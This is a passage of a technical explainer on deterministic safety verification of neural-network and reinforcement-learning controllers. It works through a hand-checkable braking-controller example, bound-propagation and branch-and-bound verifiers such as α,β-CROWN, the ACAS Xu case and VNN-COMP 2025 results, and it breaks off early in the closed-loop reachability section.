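# Deterministic safety analysis of neural-network and reinforcement-learning controllers: what it proves about known unsafe scenarios and why it cannot cover unknown ones

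## What is a known unsafe scenario, and what does deterministic analysis say about it?

Deterministic safety analysis is a mathematical check on a neural network that controls a machine. Engineers describe a dangerous situation by specifying where the machine may start, how it moves, what may disturb it and what counts as harm. They then try to prove that the network avoids harm in every case that fits the description. A successful proof is not probabilistic, and it applies only to those cases.

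A *known unsafe scenario* is a hazardous situation that engineers have identified before deployment and can therefore describe and analyse. An *unknown unsafe scenario* can also lead to harm, but nobody has identified it.

### Controllers, plants and reinforcement learning

The *controller* is the function that turns measurements into commands. The *plant* is the physical system that receives them, such as a car, an aircraft or a reactor, and equations of motion describe how it responds. Together they form a *closed loop*, in which each command changes the plant, the plant's new state changes the next measurement, and that measurement changes the next command. A slightly wrong command therefore also changes which situations the controller meets afterwards. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, treat this as the main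 difference between checking a controller and checking something such as an image classifier. A controller can pass a check at every step and still end in a collision, because small errors compound over a long run.

Reinforcement learning produces a controller without anyone writing its rules. The network starts with arbitrary weights (the numbers that determine how it combines its inputs) and operates a simulated plant. After each step, a reward function chosen by the engineers returns a score. A braking controller might receive a small penalty for a jerky ride and a very large one for a crash. Over many simulated runs, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to favor commands that led to more total reward, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. The resulting controller is called a *policy*.

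Reinforcement learning raises a policy's average reward. A policy that crashes once in a hundred thousand simulated runs can score almost as well as one that never crashes, so a high reward is weak evidence of safety in rare cases. Inspecting the network does not help much either, because its behaviour is determined by thousands or millions of weights rather than by rules that an inspector could follow.

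Engineers normally freeze the controller's weights before deployment, so it stops learning. One reason is that learning involves trying commands with uncertain results, which is harmless in a simulator but dangerous on a road. The more important reason for proofs is that a controller with frozen weights is a single mathematical function, so a proof about that function applies to the controller installed in the car. If the weights kept changing, each update would create a new function, and the old proof would no longer apply. The methods that Marzari and colleagues survey therefore certify a policy after training and before deployment.

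### From reactor accidents to driving scenarios

The term "deterministic safety analysis" comes from nuclear engineers, who were analysing lists of dangerous situations long before anyone put a neural network in a control loop. The current international guidance is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-2, Rev. 1, 2019). The stated aim of such an analysis is to confirm that a plant's equipment and operators together keep releases of radioactive material below acceptable limits.

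Deterministic analysis begins with *postulated initiating events*, which are events that analysts assume have happened, such as a pump stopping, a steam pipe breaking or a control rod withdrawing when it should not. Analysts use computer codes to calculate how temperatures, pressures and flows then develop, and compare the results with *acceptance criteria* that the regulator has approved. Under the IAEA guide, they group events that challenge the plant in a similar way and use one representative sequence to bound the whole group. For example, the group "loss of main feedwater" includes one feedwater pump stopping, all of them stopping and an isolable break in the feedwater system.

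The list comes from hazard studies, operating experience, comparison with similar plants and probabilistic analysis, and the IAEA wants operators to review it throughout the plant's life. It is meant to include "all foreseeable events with the potential for serious consequences". The word "foreseeable" limits what the list covers, and a later section discusses that limit.

In the oldest approach to deterministic safety analysis, analysts made pessimistic choices about the physical models, the equipment assumed to be working and the starting conditions. The IAEA now advises against this except where scientific knowledge is limited, because combining so many pessimistic assumptions can hide important phenomena, and conservative choices for different parameters can cancel each other out. For design basis accidents, which are the accidents a plant's design must withstand, analysts commonly combine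 realistic physical models with conservative assumptions about equipment and starting conditions. For some of these accidents, the IAEA guide also accepts combining the uncertainties statistically, because all parameters are very unlikely to take their worst values at once.

That last method counts as deterministic in nuclear usage, although it does not cover all cases. For learned controllers, "deterministic" has a stricter meaning, which is that the verdict holds for every case in the described set. A reactor analyst can often tell from the physics which direction is worse (less coolant, more decay heat) and so pick a bounding case by judgement, supported by sensitivity studies. The stricter meaning is needed in practice because a large neural network offers no such guide, and its worst case may lie at an unexpected point in the middle of an input range.

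Road transport adopted lists of scenarios for a different reason. A driver-assistance system can cause a crash while every component works as designed, for instance because the camera system cannot interpret a scene or because the designers never specified what to do in it. The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers usually call ISO 21448 or SOTIF, addresses unreasonable risk from insufficient specification or performance. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers electronic faults.

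ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) describe the four resulting areas in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality for Automated Driving Systems* as follows.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The goal is to reduce the risk of hazardous behaviour in Areas 2 and 3. Deterministic analysis is a tool for Area 2 because it needs a description of the scenario. Later sections explain why success in Area 2 does not carry over to Area 3, and what regulators now require of AI in each.

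A scenario can be known to be hazardous without being known to make a particular controller crash. A stationary obstacle in the lane is a known hazard because a car can hit it, but a given controller may well avoid it. ISO's 2021 draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* calls a functional insufficiency "potential" until someone establishes that it can lead to hazardous behaviour. Deterministic analysis is one way to find out whether it can. If the proof succeeds, the hazard remains, but the controller copes with it within the limits of the description analysed. If the analysis finds a crash instead, the engineers have a known failure, and they can retrain the network, restrict where the car may drive or add a protective system.

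### A braking controller small enough to check by hand

One small example serves for the rest of the text. It is illustrative: nobody trained this network or put it in a car, and its weights are round numbers so that a reader can redo the arithmetic. A car is d metres from a stationary obstacle and approaches it at v metres per second. The plant equations are

d′ = −v  and  v′ = −a

where the prime means rate of change per second and a is the braking deceleration in m/s². The controller is a network with two units:

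z = v − 0.25d

a = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 8)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common building block of neural networks that returns its input when positive and 0 otherwise. The formula gives no braking while z is below 0, a deceleration equal to z between 0 and 8, and a constant 8 m/s² above that, which is hard braking on a dry road. At 80 metres and 16 m/s, z is −4 and the car coasts. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, z is 5 and the car decelerates at 5 m/s². Harm means that d falls below 0 while the car is still moving.

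If the car starts 60 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, z stays between 0 and 8 throughout, so the equations are linear and their solution is d(t) = (60 + 10t)e^(−t/2). After ten seconds the car is about 1.1 metres from the obstacle and still approaching at about 0.5 m/s, but it never reaches it.

When the car starts 30 metres from the obstacle at the same speed, it fails to stop in time. Stopping is possible, because a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s needs only 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. The network commands full braking at first, when z is 12.5, but z falls as the car slows. After 1.1 seconds z drops below 8 and the network eases off the brakes too early. The car hits the obstacle 3.8 seconds after the start, at about 1.2 m/s.

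This run also shows why the closed loop matters. Marzari and colleagues distinguish *step-wise* verification, which checks a single decision of the policy, from *multi-step* verification, which checks the policy and its environment over time. A step-wise check of the rule "at 30 metres and 20 m/s, brake fully" would pass. Finding the collision requires tracking the car's motion over the next four seconds.

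### The scenario as a mathematical object

To prove anything, engineers need a scenario without loose ends. Written formally, it has five parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| X₀, starting set | every state in which the situation may begin | d from 60 to 80 m, v from 16 to 24 m/s |
| f, plant equations | how the state changes under the controller's commands | d′ = −v, v′ = −a |
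| W, disturbance set | every outside influence that the analysis allows | zero only: level road, exact sensors, brakes that deliver a at once |
| T, time horizon | how long the situation lasts | 10 seconds |
| H, harmful set | the states that count as harm | d below 0 with v above 0 |

The controller goes into the plant equations wherever a appears. The *specification*, meaning the exact statement to prove, is then:

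for all x₀ in X₀, for all disturbances w with values in W, and for all times t from 0 to T, the state x(t) is not in H.

The statement must hold in every case covered by its three "for alls". The example's starting set is a rectangle with infinitely many points, and the statement is false if even one of them leads to harm. The collision from 30 metres does not refute it, because 30 metres lies outside the rectangle. To cover that case, an engineer has to widen X₀ and repeat the analysis, which will then show that the controller fails.

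The research literature uses nearly the same definition. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a *neural feedback system* by its initial states, dynamics, perturbation set, network controller, time step, horizon and unsafe states. It also adds a goal set, and calls a system safe only if every run reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe states. The goal requirement is useful because without it, a car that never moves could count as safe. For the braking example, avoiding the unsafe states is enough, so "safe" means only that from here on.

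Their time is also discrete, while time in the braking example is continuous. This matters because a car at 24 m/s travels 2.4 metres in a tenth of a second, and a statement about the sampled moments doesn't cover what happens between them.

With disturbances, a state has a set of possible next states, one for each disturbance that W allows. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) therefore separates the states that *must* reach a given set in a number of steps from those that *may* reach it. To analyze harm, we need the "may" states, because the specification is false if a start leads to a collision under even one permitted gust of wind.

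### Testing, probability and determinism

Suppose engineers test the braking car by simulating it from every whole metre between 60 and 80 and every whole metre per second between 16 and 24. That makes 21 × 9 = 189 runs. If all of them pass, the engineers know about those 189 points, but they still haven't tested a start at 63.4 metres and 21.7 m/s. The gap hardly matters for this small network, because its behaviour changes smoothly from one grid point to the next. A large network, however, can change its command sharply in a region much smaller than the grid spacing. Testing can also disprove the specification, which takes only one collision inside the rectangle. The deliberate search for such a run is a research field called *falsification*.

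Probabilistic analysis estimates how often a controller is unsafe, giving a rate or a bound on one. It needs a distribution over the starting states and disturbances, which the five-part scenario does not contain. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also describes the non-probabilistic problem, in which a satisfaction function must be non-negative for every input in a bounded box, however likely each input is. If engineers widen the braking rectangle to include 30 metres at 20 m/s, the deterministic verdict changes from safe to unsafe, even if real cars get into that position once in ten million trips. A probabilistic analyst might call the same controller acceptable, and neither verdict would be wrong. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers often turn to probabilistic methods because they scale to larger policies. However,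 those methods give up the guarantee that the property holds for every input.

The word "deterministic" can be confusing here because reinforcement-learning researchers also use it for policies that always give the same output for the same input. The braking network is deterministic in that sense, and it hits the obstacle every time it starts from 30 metres away at 20 m/s. This repeatability helps an engineer reproduce the crash but does not prevent it. Deterministic analysis does not require a predictable world. The disturbance set can include wind, sensor noise and randomness in the policy's commands, provided somebody can state the limits within which they vary.

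### What a verifier's answer is worth

Engineers use a program called a *verifier* to try to prove that the network meets the specification. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists three possible answers: the property holds, the property is violated, or the result is unknown.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. Everything else depends on soundness, because a "proved" from an unsound verifier is less useful than an ordinary test. But soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Such a program is not *complete*, because a complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

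Papers define soundness and completeness slightly differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls an algorithm sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* also requires a sound algorithm's counterexamples to be genuine, a condition that the 2019 survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* includes in completeness instead. All the methods in that survey are sound, but only some are complete.

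Incompleteness usually comes from a deliberate approximation. The *reachable set* at time t contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbance. If it never touches the harmful set, the controller is safe. But *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of the main verifiers, states that computing this set exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear plants under neural control. Verifiers therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a larger set that is easier to handle and is guaranteed to contain every reachable state, along with some unreachable ones.

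As a crude example, suppose the analysis of the braking car ignores the details of the network and uses only the fact that its command always lies between 0 and 8 m/s². A car that starts 60 metres from the obstacle at 24 m/s might then not brake at all, and would travel 72 metres in three seconds. The computed set of distances therefore reaches down to −12 metres, which is inside the obstacle. The true distance for that start is about 17 metres, because the real controller brakes hard from the beginning.

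This error cannot produce a false proof of safety. If the oversized set had stayed clear of the obstacle, the true set inside it would have stayed clear too. When the oversized set does touch the obstacle, the result doesn't show whether the car could hit it. The verifier should then return "unknown", because reporting a violation would be a false alarm. Akinwande and colleagues describe the same difficulty in state-of-the-art tools, whose bounds are sound but may be too loose to certify a property by themselves. The standard remedy is to split the problem into smaller pieces and bound each one separately. For the braking car, the missing 29 metres come from ignoring how the network's output depends on its inputs, so a better answer has to start with tighter bounds on that output.

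## How can a network's output be bounded for every input in a set?

Tighter bounds on the braking command have to come from the network's own formula, so we can set aside the car's motion for now. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the network brakes at 5 m/s² or more whenever the distance d is between 40 and 50 metres and the speed v is between 18 and 20 m/s. This is an *input-output property*, a statement that the output meets a given condition for every input in a given set.

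This network's output is easy to bound by hand. The quantity z = v − 0.25d is smallest at the lowest speed and longest distance, where it is 18 − 12.5 = 5.5, and largest at the highest speed and shortest distance, where it is 20 − 10 = 10. The command a equals z up to 8 and stays at 8 for larger z. So a lies between 5.5 and 8, and the property holds. With hundreds of units, the formula is too complicated to analyze by hand, so the engineer needs a mechanical procedure.

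### Exact encodings

A ReLU is *inactive* when its input is negative and *active* when its input is positive. Fixing the state of every ReLU turns the whole network into a linear function, and the inputs that produce those states form a region with flat sides. Checking whether the function can drop below 5 in that region means solving a linear program, which computers do quickly.

Exact methods build on this. They write the network down as a list of constraints and add the opposite of the property:

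40 ≤ d ≤ 50,  18 ≤ v ≤ 20

z = v − 0.25d

r₁ = ReLU(z),  r₂ = ReLU(z − 8)

a = r₁ − r₂,  a < 5

A solver then looks for numbers that satisfy every line. If it finds some, they are a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the property is proved.

Two units give four combinations of active and inactive states. With both active, a = z − (z − 8) = 8, which contradicts a < 5. With the first active and the second inactive, a = z, which is at least 5.5 and so also contradicts a < 5. The other two combinations need z ≤ 0, which is impossible here, so no counterexample exists. Checking every combination this way is impractical for a network with 300 units, which has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

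Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids listing every combination of ReLU states. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex first ignores the ReLUs and finds values that satisfy the linear constraints. It then repairs, one at a time, the units whose outputs don't match their inputs. Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one for each state of a unit, only if that unit keeps needing repair. The linear constraints often become contradictory long before most units have needed a split. Solvers that combine logical case-splitting with arithmetic are called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers.

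*Mixed-integer programming* puts the cases into a form that commercial optimisation software already accepts. Take a ReLU with input y, output r, and known bounds l < 0 < u on y. A switch δ, which may only be 0 or 1, records its state:

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ y,  r ≤ uδ,  r ≤ y − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force r = y. With δ = 0, the first and third force r = 0. The optimiser minimises a over all the numbers and switches, and compares the minimum with 5. It needs l and u before it can start, and loose values slow it down, so in practice this encoding depends on the bounding methods described below.

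Both encodings are complete.

### Why the exact problem is hard

A complete method can take a very long time to finish. Katz and colleagues showed in the Reluplex paper that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, gives this as the basic reason formal verification is slow.

A proof of NP-completeness has two parts. The easier part is showing that a counterexample can be checked quickly, by running the network on it. The harder part is showing that any instance of 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of logic, can be translated into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not s", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them.

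A 3-SAT formula can be encoded as a ReLU network by making each logical variable an input x between 0 and 1. The expression ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so requiring the sum of these expressions to be at most 0 forces every input to be 0 or 1. The clause "p or q or not s" becomes ReLU(s − p − q), which is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. A second output, 1 minus the sum over all clauses, reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first sum at most 0 and the second output equal to 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do this.

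The theorem is about the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers. The contest includes 100 formulas of this type encoded as networks, each with up to 100 variables, and half of them have a solution. Three of the seven ranked tools answered all 100 correctly within the time limit, while another answered 18.

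A counterexample is a short certificate that a property fails, but nobody knows of an equally short kind of certificate that works whenever a property holds. This matters for safety because engineers most want proof that a property holds.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest alternative gives up exactness. *Interval propagation* carries a lower and an upper bound for every quantity through the network, layer by layer. In the braking example:

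- z lies in [5.5, 10], so ReLU(z) lies in [5.5, 10].
- z − 8 lies in [−2.5, 2], so ReLU(z − 8) lies in [0, 2].
- a is the first minus the second, so it lies in [5.5 − 2, 10 − 0] = [3.5, 10].

The method is sound because the computed range contains the true range, [5.5, 8]. But the computed lower bound, 3.5, is below 5, so the verifier must return "unknown" even though the property is true.

Interval arithmetic gets 3.5 by taking the smallest value of the first ReLU, which occurs at z = 5.5, and subtracting the largest value of the second, which occurs at z = 10. No car can have both values of z at once, but interval arithmetic treats the two units as if their inputs could vary independently. In a deep network, this error grows from one layer to the next.

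### Linear bound propagation

*Linear bound propagation* carries formulas through the network where interval propagation carries numbers. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input y ranges over an interval from l to u that contains zero, then

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope that the verifier may choose. If the interval does not contain zero, the unit stays in one state, and the verifier can replace it with 0 or y at no loss. (The upper line is also what remains of the mixed-integer encoding if the switch δ may take any value from 0 to 1.)

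In the braking example the first unit is always active, so ReLU(z) = z and a = z − ReLU(z − 8). For the second unit, l = −2.5 and u = 2. A lower bound on a needs an upper bound on the quantity being subtracted, so the verifier uses the upper line:

a ≥ z − (4/9)(z − 5.5) = (5/9)z + 22/9

Over the range of z this is smallest at z = 5.5, where it gives exactly 5.5. For the upper bound on a, the verifier uses the lower line with α = 1:

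a ≤ z − (z − 8) = 8

The result, [5.5, 8], is the true range and proves the property. Both calculations stay in terms of z until the last step. The two z's in the upper bound can cancel only because the formulas record that both units depend on the same z. Interval propagation loses this dependence as soon as it replaces the first unit with the bounds 5.5 and 10.

The α that best suits a single unit may not give the tightest bound on the final output. For the second unit alone, α = 0 is the more natural choice, because the two lines then enclose an area of 4.5 rather than 5.6. But with α = 0 the upper bound would have been a ≤ z, or 10, no better than intervals. The verifier α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN) therefore adjusts the slopes of all its units together, which is what the "α" in its name refers to. It does this by gradient ascent, a step-by-step search for the values that give the tightest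 final bound.

For larger networks, the verifier works backward from the output, using a procedure described in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's units and replaces each unit with one of its two lines, depending on the sign of the unit's weight. It then substitutes the formula for the previous layer and repeats until only the network's inputs are left. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in training. Before the verifier can draw a unit's lines, it needs l and u for that unit, which it gets by running the same procedure with that unit as the output. The method also works for functions other than ReLUs, such as tanh, sine and multiplication, because they have enclosing lines too.

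Linear bounds are usually looser than in this example. For the whole starting set from the previous section, with d from 60 to 80 and v from 16 to 24, z runs from −4 to 9, and both units can be in either state. The true range of a is [0, 8]. Intervals give [−1, 9], and linear bounds with the best slopes give about [−0.31, 8.31]. A verifier that relied on one such pass could not rule out a command to speed up. Every unit that could be in either state adds a gap between its two lines, and a large network can have thousands of such units.

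### Branch-and-bound

Splitting the problem into pieces tightens the bounds. In *branch-and-bound*, the verifier discards each piece whose bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. It has proved the property for the whole input set once no pieces are left.

The verifier can split the input set. Interval propagation failed to prove a ≥ 5 over the whole rectangle, but it succeeds if the verifier first splits both input ranges in half.

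| Distance d (m) | Speed v (m/s) | Range of z | Interval bounds on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–45 | 18–19 | 6.75 to 9 | 5.75 to 9 |
| 40–45 | 19–20 | 7.75 to 10 | 5.75 to 10 |
| 45–50 | 18–19 | 5.5 to 7.75 | 5.5 to 7.75 |
| 45–50 | 19–20 | 6.5 to 8.75 | 5.75 to 8.75 |

Every lower bound is now above 5. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds because the approximation error shrinks with the piece and more units are always active or always inactive within it. In the third row, the second unit is always inactive, and the interval result is exact.

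Halving every input range works for a controller with a handful of inputs, since five inputs give 32 pieces per round. But a small colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and halving all of them would give too many pieces to check. For such networks, verifiers split on the units instead. They pick a ReLU that could be active or inactive and analyse each case separately.

On the wide rectangle, where z runs from −4 to 9, this leaves three cases. If both units are inactive, z is at most 0 and a = 0. If only the first is active, z lies between 0 and 8 and a = z. If both are active, a = 8. Together, the cases give exactly [0, 8]. In the second case, the verifier has to keep the condition z ≤ 8 along with the formula a = z. Otherwise the upper bound would be 9, because z reaches 9 elsewhere in the rectangle. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to an efficient method for including such conditions in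 the linear bounds.

Splitting on units is complete for ReLU networks because there are finitely many combinations of unit states, and fixing every state leaves a linear program. The worst case is still exponential, but good bounds usually rule out many combinations at once. Splitting the input set also succeeds eventually, except when the property holds with no margin. For example, intervals will never prove a ≤ 8 for the braking network by splitting d and v, because some piece always has z values on both sides of 8, which makes its upper bound slightly too high.

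The order of the splits strongly affects the running time. The simplest rule halves the longest side of the box, but which side is longest depends on the units. Measuring distance in kilometres, for example, would make its range in the braking example tiny. A better rule multiplies each side's length by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, then splits the side with the largest product. For the braking example on the smaller rectangle, the lower bound in terms of the inputs is a ≥ 0.556v − 0.139d + 2.44. Distance scores 0.139 × 10 = 1.39 and speed scores 0.556 × 2 = 1.11, so the verifier splits distance, whatever the units. Lookahead branching, which was added to α,β-CROWN and the solver Marabou in 2026, compares the consequences of candidate splits before choosing one. In its developers' experiments, it solved up to 57% more problems.

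### How α,β-CROWN combines the methods

A modern verifier runs these methods in order, from the one that needs the least computation to the one that needs the most. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes the usual sequence for control problems.

1. *Look for a counterexample.* The tool starts from many inputs at once and moves each in the direction that brings the property closest to failing. When a step leaves the allowed set, the tool moves the input back to it. This is *projected gradient descent*. One genuine violation ends the run.
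2. *Bound once.* If the search finds nothing, the tool computes linear bounds for the whole input set without splitting it. For easy properties this is already a proof.
3. *Branch and bound.* Otherwise it splits the set and bounds the pieces in parallel, tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor. It keeps looking for counterexamples inside the pieces, where they may be easier to find. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

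The search for a counterexample cannot prove anything, but it saves the tool from spending hours trying to prove something false. The second step is sound and incomplete, and the third makes the sequence complete, at least with unlimited time. (This is a statement about exact arithmetic. Computers round, and a later section takes up what that does to a proof.)

Each year the tool's developers add ways to avoid unnecessary computation. Kaulen and colleagues describe the main addition of 2025, Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a piece that cannot contain a counterexample. The developers report that it cut total running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

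### ACAS Xu, the founding case

Neural-network verification became a field because of a problem in aviation. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that tell an aircraft how to avoid another one nearby, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in tables that took up about 2 gigabytes. Researchers trained neural networks to imitate the tables, which reduced the storage needed to about 5 megabytes. The networks fit easily on an aircraft's computer, but engineers could not read them as they could read the tables.

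There are 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and range of times until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

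Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ten properties of these networks. One, roughly as Genin, Papusha and colleagues put it in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, is that the system should not raise an alert if the intruder is far away and much slower. Another is that the network must not choose "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Like the braking property, both specify a box of inputs and a comparison of outputs.

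Researchers now check the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 questions. The original runs took anywhere from seconds to days, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and some never finished. In 2025 the competition allowed 116 seconds per question. Three tools answered all 186 correctly, once the organisers allowed a rounding tolerance of one millionth when judging counterexamples. α,β-CROWN typically took 6 to 9 seconds per question, including about 6 seconds to start up, and the tool nnenum finished most questions in under 3 seconds.

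Of the 186 properties, 139 hold and 47 fail. α,β-CROWN searches for counterexamples first, so it typically found a failure in about 6.4 seconds, barely more than its start-up time. Most proofs took 7.4 to 8.7 seconds. A solver once needed days for this problem. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now shows engineers how to solve it in the 2026 release of MATLAB.

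### What verifiers could do in 2025

ACAS Xu is small by current standards. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives a broader picture because it runs competing tools on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The problems were grouped into 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, each a set of related networks and properties. A benchmark needed votes from at least half of the participants to be regular.

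A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost 150. The organisers then rescaled each benchmark so that the best tool on it received 100, which makes 1,600 the highest possible total in the regular track. Kaulen and colleagues report these results, with no rounding tolerance on counterexamples:

| Tool | Main technique | Benchmarks entered | Questions answered correctly | Score |
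|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch-and-bound | 16 | 2,575 | 1,566.9 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning from logic solvers, with approximate bounds | 16 | 2,437 | 1,430.2 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, with splitting | 15 | 2,092 | 1,228.4 |
| CORA | zonotopes, with splitting | 14 | 1,872 | 987.2 |
| NNV | star sets | 15 | 1,101 | 796.4 |
| nnenum | star sets | 11 | 1,596 | 740.3 |
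| SobolBox | sampling and local search | 9 | 1,439 | 593.3 |

Zonotopes and star sets are flat-sided shapes that, like linear bounds, preserve some of the dependencies between units. SobolBox samples inputs and does not produce proofs, and its developer labels its "holds" verdicts as unsound. The winner leads partly because it covered more benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, nnenum did as well and ran faster, but it entered only 11 of the 16 benchmarks. Still, the organisers conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bounds computed on graphics processors inside branch-and-bound. According to Zhou and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team has won every year since 2021.

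Network size is a poor guide to how difficult these questions are. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 125 of 200 on two small vision transformters with about 70,000 parameters each. Some of the classifier questions let only a single pixel change, which leaves most units either active or inactive throughout, whereas changing every pixel a little can leave many units undecided. A transformer also contains functions that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. The success rates also depend on how the questions are selected, and the transformer benchmark excludes those that a simple linear-bound pass could answer.

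Splitting the input set works best when a network has few inputs, as some controllers do. The braking network has two, and an ACAS Xu network has five. The output of a controller that steers from camera images is much harder to bound, because every pixel is an input.

The VNN-COMP organisers scheduled the seventh edition for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon, where they planned to finalise and present the results (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

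### Why a proved property is not yet a proof of safe behaviour

Genin and colleagues count about 50 safety-related properties that researchers have verified for the ACAS Xu networks, but they ask whether anyone can verify the safety of a neural collision-avoidance system even in principle. An input-output property restricts only a single decision, and one obstacle they list is the cumulative effect of many decisions. This effect let the braking car pass a step-wise check at 30 metres and still crash.

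The braking example shows this gap. Linear bounds proved that the network brakes at 5.5 m/s² or more whenever d is between 40 and 50 metres and v is between 18 and 20 m/s. Braking at 5.5 m/s² from 20 m/s takes about 36 metres, so a car that kept braking at that rate would stop in time. But a second controller could give the same commands down to 40 metres and release the brakes below that. The same property would hold for it, because the proof covers only inputs within those ranges. A car that starts 45 metres away at 20 m/s leaves them within a second, when it reaches the 40-metre mark at about 18 m/s. It then coasts into the obstacle at that speed.

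Adding more boxes helps only if someone knows which boxes and commands would be enough. *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, by Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, describes this gap, noting that network verification often leaves out the system's dynamics. The omission had consequences for ACAS Xu. Stony Brook University's *Verifying Neural Networks to Avoid Air-to-Air Collisions* mentions a closed-loop study whose title calls the neural compression of an early prototype "unsafe".

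The missing properties can be derived from a model of the motion, as *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* points out. Genin and colleagues did this for a deliberately simple problem, in which a small network trained by reinforcement learning moves an aircraft up or down to avoid an intruder that tries to intercept it. They used the equations of motion to work out which states are *critical*, meaning that the aircraft can still escape, but only if it acts suitably now. If the network acts suitably in every critical state, it avoids every collision.

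The researchers divided the possible states into 23.2 million small cubes, of which about 185,000 were critical, and ran an SMT solver on each critical cube. The solver proved about 21,400 of them safe, and more than 90% of the rest contained a counterexample. In a random sample of encounters, only 9.9% passed through a critical cube, so ordinary simulation would seldom have tested the network's decisions there. The network failed most of the properties needed for collision-free flight, and the researchers could specify those properties only because they had first analysed how the aircraft move.

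## How is a controller checked together with the system it controls?

Closed-loop reachability analysis covers every possible run of a controller and the system it controls in one computation. For a car, it starts with a set of possible initial states, computes the states the car could reach a moment later, and repeats this until the scenario ends.

### One step at a time

The basic procedure has four steps.

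1. Enclose the starting states in a set with a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's command for every state in the set, with the methods of the previous section.
3. Apply the plant equations to every state in the set, with every command inside those bounds and every allowed disturbance. Enclose the results in a new set.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps the harmful set. If it doesn't, return to step 2 with the new set, until the time horizon is reached.

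Each computed set over-approximates the reachable set. If none overlaps the harmful set, the specification is proved up to the horizon. An overlap may be a false alarm, so Akinwande and colleagues call it inconclusive.

Most controllers read their sensors at fixed intervals and hold each command until the next reading. A discrete-time model describes the system only at those moments. Engineers often derive one with *Euler's method*, which multiplies each rate of change by the length of the step and adds the result to the old value. For the braking car and a step of half a second, this gives

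d⁺ = d − 0.5v,  v⁺ = v − 0.5a

where the plus sign marks the value after the step. The model is rough. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second ends up a metre farther from the obstacle than Euler's method predicts, because the method ignores the loss of speed during the step. Continuous-time tools keep the original equations and compute sets that also cover the moments between readings.

### How small errors become a false alarm

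Suppose the car starts 40 to 50 metres from the obstacle, at 18 to 20 m/s. For these inputs, the network's commands range from 5.5 to 8 m/s², as calculated in the previous section. Because this range is exact, any error in the next calculation comes from combining the network with the plant.

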